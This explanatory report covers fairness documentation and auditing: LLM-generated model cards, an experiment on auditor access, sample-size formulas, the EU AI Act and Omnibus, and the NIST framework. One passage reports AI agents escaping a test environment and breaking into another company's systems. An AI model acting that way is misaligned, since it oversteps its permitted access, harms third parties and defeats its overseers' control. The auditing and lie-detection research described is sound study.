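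The software could find fairness results only if someone had published them. When the researchers withheld the papers associated with 26 of the models, it found no results for combinations of factors for any of those models.

Zhang and colleagues go further by filling blank fields with information from similar models' cards. Their software can borrow intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations, but should not borrow facts specific to one model, such as its developer. In their own example, though, it also borrowed the model's licence. The software labels borrowed text, but the text may still be false for the new model. For the invented bank, the software could copy a statement about low bias from another lender's card even though the two lenders have different applicants.

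Asking another language model to review a generated model card is a weak safeguard. In the same study, two language models gave the generated cards slightly higher average scores than cards written by human annotators. Two groups of human reviewers assessed a smaller sample, and both preferred the human-written cards. Yang, Kim and Yoon also use a language model to check completed cards against AI laws and guidelines. The model's scores for violations broadly agreed with experts' scores (correlation 0.63), but it assesses only the description it receives, so a false statement on the card could hide a violation.

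Automation is safer for facts that software can copy directly from the source. The bank's test program could write the counts, rates, dates and version numbers into the card each time it runs, and mark old results as out of date when the model changes. The software should leave blank any field it has no evidence for, and the model's owner should check the text and remain responsible for it.

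## An experiment on what outside auditors need

An outsider who wants to check a developer's published results has to test the system, but auditors and companies disagree about how much access that requires. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published an experiment that measured how much an auditor gains from access to a model's internals, more queries, and more computing power. Queries and computing power helped much more than access to internals in estimating a gap in selection rates, but access to internals was decisive in telling a model's real answers from altered ones.

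### How the experiment worked

The researchers used a neural network, called a probe, in place of an auditor. They trained it to turn information about a model into an audit result, then varied its access to the model and its computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's yes-or-no predictions. The next level added the raw score behind each prediction. Further levels added the model's three hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with the one closest to the output. Computing power meant the probe's size, which ranged from 500 to 200,000 parameters in the fairness task.

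In that task, the probe had to estimate the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' selection rates. Each model has only one gap, so the probe needed many models to learn from. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data with five inputs, one of which was group membership. During training they penalised some classifiers for treating the groups differently and rewarded others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps. They used 1,155 classifiers to train the probe, 242 to tune it and 253 to test it.

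For each estimate, the probe received 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries, half from each group, and the classifier's responses. The researchers compared the estimate with the gap they had measured on 10,000 other cases. The table shows how much each resource reduced the average error.

| Resource increased | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|
| Size of the probe | 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries |
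| Number of queries, for probes with at least 10,000 parameters | 4 to 10 points |
| Access to the model's internals | 1 to 3 points |

Access to the internals reduced the error by only one or two points with 4 or 10 queries. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates, so access could improve them only slightly.

This makes sense because a selection rate is an average of the model's outputs. An auditor who sees the outputs already has the right kind of information and is limited mainly by how many she has. The benefit of computing power comes partly from the experiment's design. A set of 100 queries gave the probe 5,450 inputs, which left some of the smaller probes with only one or two units in each layer. An auditor who just counts approvals needs hardly any computing power.

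### Detecting altered answers

In another task, the probe received a query and a reported answer, and classified whether the answer was the model's real response. The researchers measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen altered answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time.

With only yes-or-no answers, the probe stayed at about 50% regardless of its size or the number of queries. A bare "yes" looks the same whether or not it is genuine, so the probe would have needed information about how the model should answer to spot a false one. Adding the raw score raised the result by 8 points on average, and the hidden layer closest to the output added another 6. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added 5, probably because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. More queries helped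 up to about 100 per model, while larger probes rarely helped.

A third task tested lie detection on four large language models. Access to one hidden layer gave most of the available benefit, but the probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data.

The exact figures for the small classifiers will not carry over to a bank's lending model or a CV screener. Each classifier had 865 parameters and used data from simple invented distributions, while large language models have billions of parameters. The researchers also trained the probe on more than a thousand models whose true gaps they knew, and a real auditor would not have such models. The published comparisons use the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, so a typical run would do worse. But Goyal and colleagues note that a different audit method might do better with the same resources.

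The explanation for the fairness result should hold for larger models, because a selection rate depends only on outputs. The result for altered answers is harder to extend, because a company would normally supply both the answers and the internal data, and an auditor would have to check that both were genuine.

### How many cases a fairness test needs

The number of queries matters because a small sample can show a gap where none exists, or miss a real one. If s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of two groups, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people tested, the standard error of the difference is

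SE = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂]

Suppose an auditor tests 100 men and 100 women, and the system selects 50% of the men and 45% of the women. The standard error of the gap is about 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points in favour of women to 19 points in favour of men. The auditor therefore cannot establish from this test which group the system favours.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning a large enough test. An auditor usually wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. With equal numbers in each group, she needs

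n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / gap²

For rates of 50% and 45%, this comes to about 1,560 people per group, or 3,120 in total. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. If the rules allow a gap of up to 3 points, and the auditor wants to show that a 5-point gap exceeds the limit, she has to replace the gap in the formula with the 2-point excess, which raises the number to about 9,750 people per group.

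Comparing error rates often requires more people than comparing selection rates, because only some of those tested count towards an error rate. To distinguish false negative rates of 50% and 45%, an auditor needs about 1,560 qualified applicants from each group. If one applicant in five is qualified, that means testing 7,800 from each. In Singh and colleagues' example using US income data, a test of this kind needed about 1.6 times as many people as a test of selection rates.

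### Small groups and many groups

Combining characteristics quickly produces groups too small to test. If 4% of an employer's 10,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, half of those are women, and a quarter of the women are over 50, the auditor has 50 older minority women. At a selection rate near 50%, the standard error for that group alone is 7 points. Even with an unlimited comparison group, a gap would have to be about 20 points for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting it. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) therefore favours confidence intervals over single estimates for such groups.

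An auditor with query access can add invented applicants to a small group, which is one reason a high query limit is useful. But invented applicants may not resemble real ones, and they have no recorded outcomes, so the auditor cannot use them to calculate error rates.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 40 combinations of sex, ethnicity and age, about two will fail a test at the 5% level even if the system is fair. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) deals with this by calculating margins of error that hold for all the groups at once.

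Their method resamples the auditor's own data. She draws a new dataset of the same size at random from the original records, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. She recalculates every group's gap and notes the largest change from the original results, after adjusting for group size. She repeats this several hundred times and finds the value that the largest change exceeds in only 5% of the samples. She uses this value to set the margin for every group. Because it is based on the largest change across all groups, she can be about 95% confident that every true gap falls within its margin. The margins are wider for small groups, typically twice as wide for a group a quarter of the size.

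An auditor who only wants to decide where to investigate can accept a few false alarms. Cherian and Candès therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, as the researchers who studied pymetrics did. Cherian and Candès searched ProPublica's COMPAS data for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate more than five percentage points above average, and allowed about 10% of the flags to be wrong. Among black defendants, the method traced the high false positive rate to younger people. It also flagged nearly every group under 25, a pattern that comparing only black and white defendants would miss.

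Using positive predictive value, Northpointe's preferred measure, the method flagged unusually low values for women, women under 25 and white women under 25. High scores were therefore less reliable for these women than for other defendants. Both analyses needed only predictions, outcomes and demographic records, with no access to the model's internals.

### Getting more from each query

Queries to a commercial language model cost money, and providers may limit their number. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) use fewer queries by choosing each batch based on the answers so far. They estimate the difference between groups in how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

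The auditor starts with a small, balanced batch of queries. She then trains two small language models that both roughly reproduce the answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two values. Next, she queries the audited model on the texts on which the small models disagree most, since those answers will narrow the range fastest. She repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

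In a test on a hate speech detector with a deliberately planted bias, this method needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while sampling each group separately at random needed 5,956. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 1,268 to 7,652, so the reduction could be closer to ninefold than the reported 41-fold.

The researchers also asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to infer people's occupations from short biographies, and compared its performance on men and women. Their method needed 340 queries, compared with 1,748 for ordinary sampling. If an average error of 0.05 was acceptable, the advantage was smaller, with 148 queries against 212. For roughly the first 100 queries, the method did worse than ordinary sampling. The actual performance gap between men and women was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so even an error of 0.02 could leave considerable doubt about its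 size.

The method saves queries, but the auditor still needs a large collection of texts with known groups and correct answers. Retraining the small models after every batch also takes a lot of computing power. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this may put the method beyond the independent auditors they want to help. They also warn that when the small models differ greatly from the audited one, as with GPT-4.1-mini, the range is only a guide to the uncertainty and not a guarantee.

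*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes instead that several auditors share the work by querying the same language model separately and exchanging only summary counts. Together they can cover more people, and a wider range of people, than any one of them could.

### Protecting an audit from misleading evidence

An audited organisation can supply misleading explanations or answers, so an auditor needs evidence that was not selected or prepared by the organisation. Cen and Alur argue that querying a system shows faithfully how it would behave in practice. This holds only if the auditor queries the same system that makes the real decisions, because a separate copy provided for the audit may have different instructions, filters or cut-offs.

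If the organisation logs each decision with its inputs and the model version, she can check this by resubmitting past cases and seeing whether the answers match. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so for them she would have to compare rates over many cases. She can also submit some unannounced test cases through the ordinary application route, and choose for herself which past records to examine.

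Independent data, such as the public records ProPublica used to examine COMPAS, protects against an organisation choosing records that make its system look good. When only the organisation holds the data, outsiders have to trust the totals it gives them, as reporters did when Amsterdam ran their tests on its own computers.

Good-faith efforts to protect privacy can also make data less reliable for audits. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health-care coverage. It compared audits based on totals with audits based on individual records, with and without the model's outputs. Removing details from individual records or anonymising them could greatly increase the error in fairness estimates. One technique, synthetic data, replaces real records with artificial ones that have similar statistics, and may lose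 the unusual cases that more often come from minorities.

Totals are easier to protect. An organisation can use differential privacy, which adds a small random number to each count so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. Adding 3 hardly changes a count of 400 wrongful flags but raises a count of 5 by 60%, so the smallest groups again get the least reliable results.

### The dispute over access

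Many auditors want more than the ability to query a model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* for deeper access to models and for access to documents, methods and internal test results. According to Zaccour and colleagues, organisations currently grant access mostly on their own terms, regardless of what the audit requires.

Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal information. The concern is reasonable, since outsiders have extracted training data and copied a model's abilities using queries alone. Cen and Alur count lower risk as one advantage of query access, though they leave open when auditors need deeper access.

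The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) covers a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such arrangements. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings might disclose trade secrets. Narrower restrictions are possible. For example, pymetrics could remove confidential details from researchers' work but could not veto their findings.

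A security investigation in 2026 shows how restrictive the terms can be. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. No other outsiders investigated the incident.

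Goyal and colleagues suggest that the two sides could bargain over all three resources, not just access. A lender that refuses to reveal its model's internals could offer an auditor thousands of extra queries, which would probably improve an estimate of selection rates more than seeing the internals would. But if those queries go to a copy of the model that the lender controls, the auditor still needs logs or unannounced tests to confirm that real applicants get the same answers.

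## The EU AI Act and the NIST framework: records required across the lifecycle

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require companies that bring new CV-ranking software to market in the European Union to document how they chose their data, how they tested for bias and how they plan to monitor the product after sale. The Act also gives rejected applicants a right to an explanation. In the United States, the standards institute NIST recommends similar work in a voluntary framework. Neither text prescribes a fairness metric or a maximum acceptable gap between groups, and developers produce most of the evidence themselves.

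### When the duties start and who has them

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Most of its record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and screening job applicants. The company that develops a CV-ranking tool is its "provider", and an employer that uses it is a "deployer".

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III.

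A tool already on the market on that date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. One lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same model. A company that sells its first copy in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could keep selling the tool to private employers for years without producing the required records. For tools intended for public authorities, such as a city's personnel department, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

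An employer can also become a provider without intending to. If it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, it may have changed the product's purpose to a high-risk one and taken on the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's developer must then give the employer technical documentation, a list of known limitations and access for testing. The developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

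### Examining the data for bias

The first records concern data. The amended text of Article 10, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to have procedures covering their design choices, the origin of the data, labelling and any gaps. Providers must also state what they assume the data measure. For example, the provider of a CV-ranking tool that learns from past hiring decisions assumes that managers hired the best candidates. A similar record for the American health-care score would have shown that the score used cost as a proxy for need.

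The provider must examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under Article 10, this applies especially to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. A CV-ranking tool can do this if employers hire mostly from the top of its list and the provider retrains it on those hires. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

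Testing for bias by ethnicity usually requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally forbids companies to process. The same restriction applies to data on health, religion and sexual orientation, but not to data on sex or age. The original AI Act gave providers of high-risk systems an exception for bias testing. The Omnibus moved this exception to a new Article 4a, which is already in force, so providers can start testing before it becomes mandatory.

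A provider may use the exception only if it cannot effectively detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict reuse of the data, control and document who sees them, and record why it needed them. It must not give other parties access, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

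Article 4a also allows employers to test the high-risk tools they use, and allows providers and users of other AI systems to test theirs, but it does not require any of them to do so. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended allowing this only where strictly necessary, according to National Law Review, and the final text includes that condition.

The last two safeguards protect applicants but make the results harder to check. Once the provider deletes the ethnicity data, nobody can repeat the test on the same people. The provider can still keep the counts for each group, the test code and the version it tested, although counts for very small groups might identify someone. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would also prevent an outside auditor from seeing the data. The auditor could instead send tests for the provider to run, as reporters did in Amsterdam.

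### What the technical documentation must contain

Before selling the tool, the provider must write technical documentation that shows how it meets the Act's requirements, and must then keep it up to date. Article 11 sets this duty and Annex IV lists the minimum contents. Those that bear most on bias and explanation are:

- the tool's general logic, what it is designed to optimise, and the main design choices with the reasons for them
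- where the training data came from, how the provider selected them and how people labelled them
- the test data, the metrics for accuracy and for "potentially discriminatory impacts", and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
- the tool's known limits, including its accuracy for the groups it is meant to assess
- changes over the lifecycle, and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale

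Annex IV therefore covers much of what a good model card contains, but a provider can be fined for leaving this information out. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, and the Omnibus extends this option to somewhat larger ones. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the tool goes on the market.

Providers have to decide what counts as an "appropriate" measure against bias or "sufficiently representative" data, unless a technical standard specifies this. Under the Act, once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system whose provider has followed the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards on managing bias (prEN 18283) and on the quality and governance of datasets (prEN 18284).

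These standards are late. The Omnibus gives the "delayed availability of standards" as one reason for the postponement, and warns that without timely standards and guidance, member states may interpret and apply the rules differently. The duties will now begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. If they are not, the Commission can adopt its own specifications.

### Logs and instructions for employers

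The tool must automatically record events throughout its lifetime. According to RGPD's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, which reproduces the legal text, these logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and allow both the provider and the employer to monitor the tool. The Act does not list the events a CV-ranking tool must record, but the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, suggests logging inputs, outputs, times and any changes users make.

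Logs that meet the Act's general purposes may still lack the detail needed to reproduce one applicant's rank. Her rank depends on everyone else who applied, so an examiner would need all the CVs, the job description, the employer's settings and the version of the model. Employers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, much less time than US lenders must keep credit applications. An applicant who hears about a pattern of rejections a year later may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the logs.

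According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the employer must also receive instructions for use that are clear enough for it to interpret the tool's output. The instructions must state the tool's accuracy, its known risks and how recruiters must supervise it. Two of the most useful items are conditional. The provider must include performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and describe the tool's ability to explain its output "where applicable", so a provider could use the second condition to sell a tool that can't explain its output.

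### Checks before and after sale

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a CV-ranking tool checks its own documentation, signs a declaration that the tool complies, and registers it in a public EU database. No outsider has to examine the tool before it goes on sale. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can currently require an outside assessor.

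Some deployers must also assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A city that ranks applicants for its own jobs is therefore covered, but an ordinary private employer is not. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment they have already done.

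After sale, the provider must collect and review evidence of how the tool performs. The original Act required the Commission to write a compulsory template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaces this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt the plan to their own organisation. A provider could monitor overall accuracy every month but compare results between groups only once a year. Yearly comparisons could be too infrequent, since the bias in Amsterdam's model changed direction soon after it went live.

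National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of these duties. If one company develops both the CV-ranking tool and the general-purpose model it is built on, the European Commission's AI Office enforces them instead. Fines for breaching most duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Applicants can complain to an authority themselves.

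### The applicant's right to an explanation

Suppose a hiring tool ranks an applicant 140th out of 200, and the retailer's recruiters read only the top 30 CVs. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the process and the main elements of the decision. If she asked, the retailer would have to tell her which aspects of her application counted most and that the tool decided which CVs recruiters read.

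The retailer did not build the tool, so it may not know the second part. It relies on the provider's instructions and any explanation the software produces. Article 86 does not require anyone to test whether that explanation is faithful. If the tool is a language model, its written reasons may omit the influence of her name.

The start date of this right is also unclear. The Omnibus postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set out the main duties, but not the chapter that contains Article 86. That chapter's general starting date was 2 August 2026, which the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) gave in a consumer manual written before the Omnibus. An applicant rejected in autumn 2026 could argue that the right already applies. The employer could reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules making its tool high-risk do not apply until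 December 2027. The employer's reading seems more likely to prevail, since nothing makes the tool high-risk until those rules apply.

### What Dun & Bradstreet Austria adds

Some applicants already have a right to an explanation under data protection law. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that the customer might not be able to pay. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute over what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose reached the Court.

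The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, so a general description of credit scoring would not be enough.

The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. A customer who receives a formula with several hundred inputs cannot tell whether she was refused the contract because of an out-of-date address. The Court suggested that a company could instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation.

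Companies often object that such information would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law had, as a rule, allowed them to refuse access on this ground, but the Court rejected any such general exclusion. A company that relies on a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority may therefore see the formula while the customer receives only an explanation. This lets the authority check the company's account without the company publishing its model, although the customer has to rely on the authority to check it well.

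Which right the applicant ranked 140th can use depends largely on the part people played in her rejection. The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be such a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. If her rank meant that no recruiter opened her CV, she could make the same argument. If a recruiter read it and used the rank as one factor among several, the GDPR right probably would not apply. Article 86 is broader because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

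### What the NIST framework asks for

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and can be used for any AI system. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation first maps the system's purpose, its context and the people it could affect, and then measures the risks identified.

Under Measure 2.9, organisations should explain, validate and document the model, and interpret its output in context. For the CV-ranking tool, this means checking that recruiters understand what they can and cannot infer from a rank of 140. Under Measure 2.11, organisations should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. NIST distinguishes bias in data and calculations from bias in institutions and in human judgement, so the evaluation should cover both the ranking and how recruiters use it.

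The NIST framework's companion Playbook suggests several fairness metrics, including demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, but the framework does not prescribe one. The Playbook also suggests comparing overlapping groups and developing measures with affected communities. This advice is more concrete than the AI Act's wording on bias, but an organisation can choose which parts to follow, does not have to publish anything, and faces no penalty under the framework for a poor evaluation.

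The framework's content may change. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction plainly covers the 2023 text's category on diversity, equity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risks. Measure 2.11 does not use those words, but a revision could narrow the advice that accompanies it. NIST had separately planned a formal review by 2028. An organisation that claims to follow the framework should therefore name the version it used.

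### Who can check the evidence

The AI Act gives authorities much better access than the public.

| Record for a CV-ranking tool | Who writes or keeps it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and bias tests | Provider | Authorities, on request |
| Instructions for use | Provider | Employers, and the public through the EU database |
| Declaration that the tool complies | Provider | The public, through the same database |
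| Logs | Provider and employer | Authorities, on request |
| Explanation of a decision | Employer | The applicant |

Market surveillance authorities can also demand the training and test data and, if other checks are not enough, the source code. National bodies that enforce equality law can request the documentation when they need it for their work. Under the Omnibus, these requests go through the market surveillance authority, though the bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. If the documentation is not enough to determine whether discrimination occurred, an equality body can ask for a technical test of the tool. The Act does not give journalists or academics any of these powers.

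The right to test is valuable because documents can repeat a provider's mistakes. Yang, Kim and Yoon observe that most regulatory audits of AI rely mainly on documentation. A provider may pool hundreds of jobs, as pymetrics did, and accurately record that it found no bias. An authority that reads the file without requesting the underlying data or running its own test would probably miss the problem. Under the NIST framework, outsiders see only what the organisation chooses to show them.

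### Should the rules name a metric?

The best argument for leaving the choice of fairness metric open is that no single metric suits every use. The AI Act covers tools that mark exams and assess asylum claims as well as tools that rank CVs, and the harm from each kind of error differs from one use to another. The metrics also conflict, so a law could not require all of them. Alenezi cites research showing that developers lack agreed definitions and scales for fairness.

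Some critics want the Act to require less. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus allowed more time for compliance without fixing this. A compulsory metric would add to the burden, particularly for small companies.

This flexibility lets providers choose flattering measures. Suppose a tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women, and 80% of the people it shortlists in each group are qualified. One provider could report an impact ratio of 0.67, while another selling an identical tool could report that its shortlists are equally reliable for men and women. Both would have documented a bias test, but an employer comparing the two reports might conclude that only the first tool puts women at a disadvantage. New York City's Local Law 144 avoids this by requiring everyone to report the impact ratio, though that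 ratio has its own faults.

Letting providers choose a fairness metric is easier to defend than letting them decide whether to disclose it. Regulators could let each provider choose a metric that fits the use, but require the provider to record that metric and the largest acceptable gap between groups before testing. The provider would then have to publish both with the counts for each group, which outsiders could use to calculate the measures it had left out.
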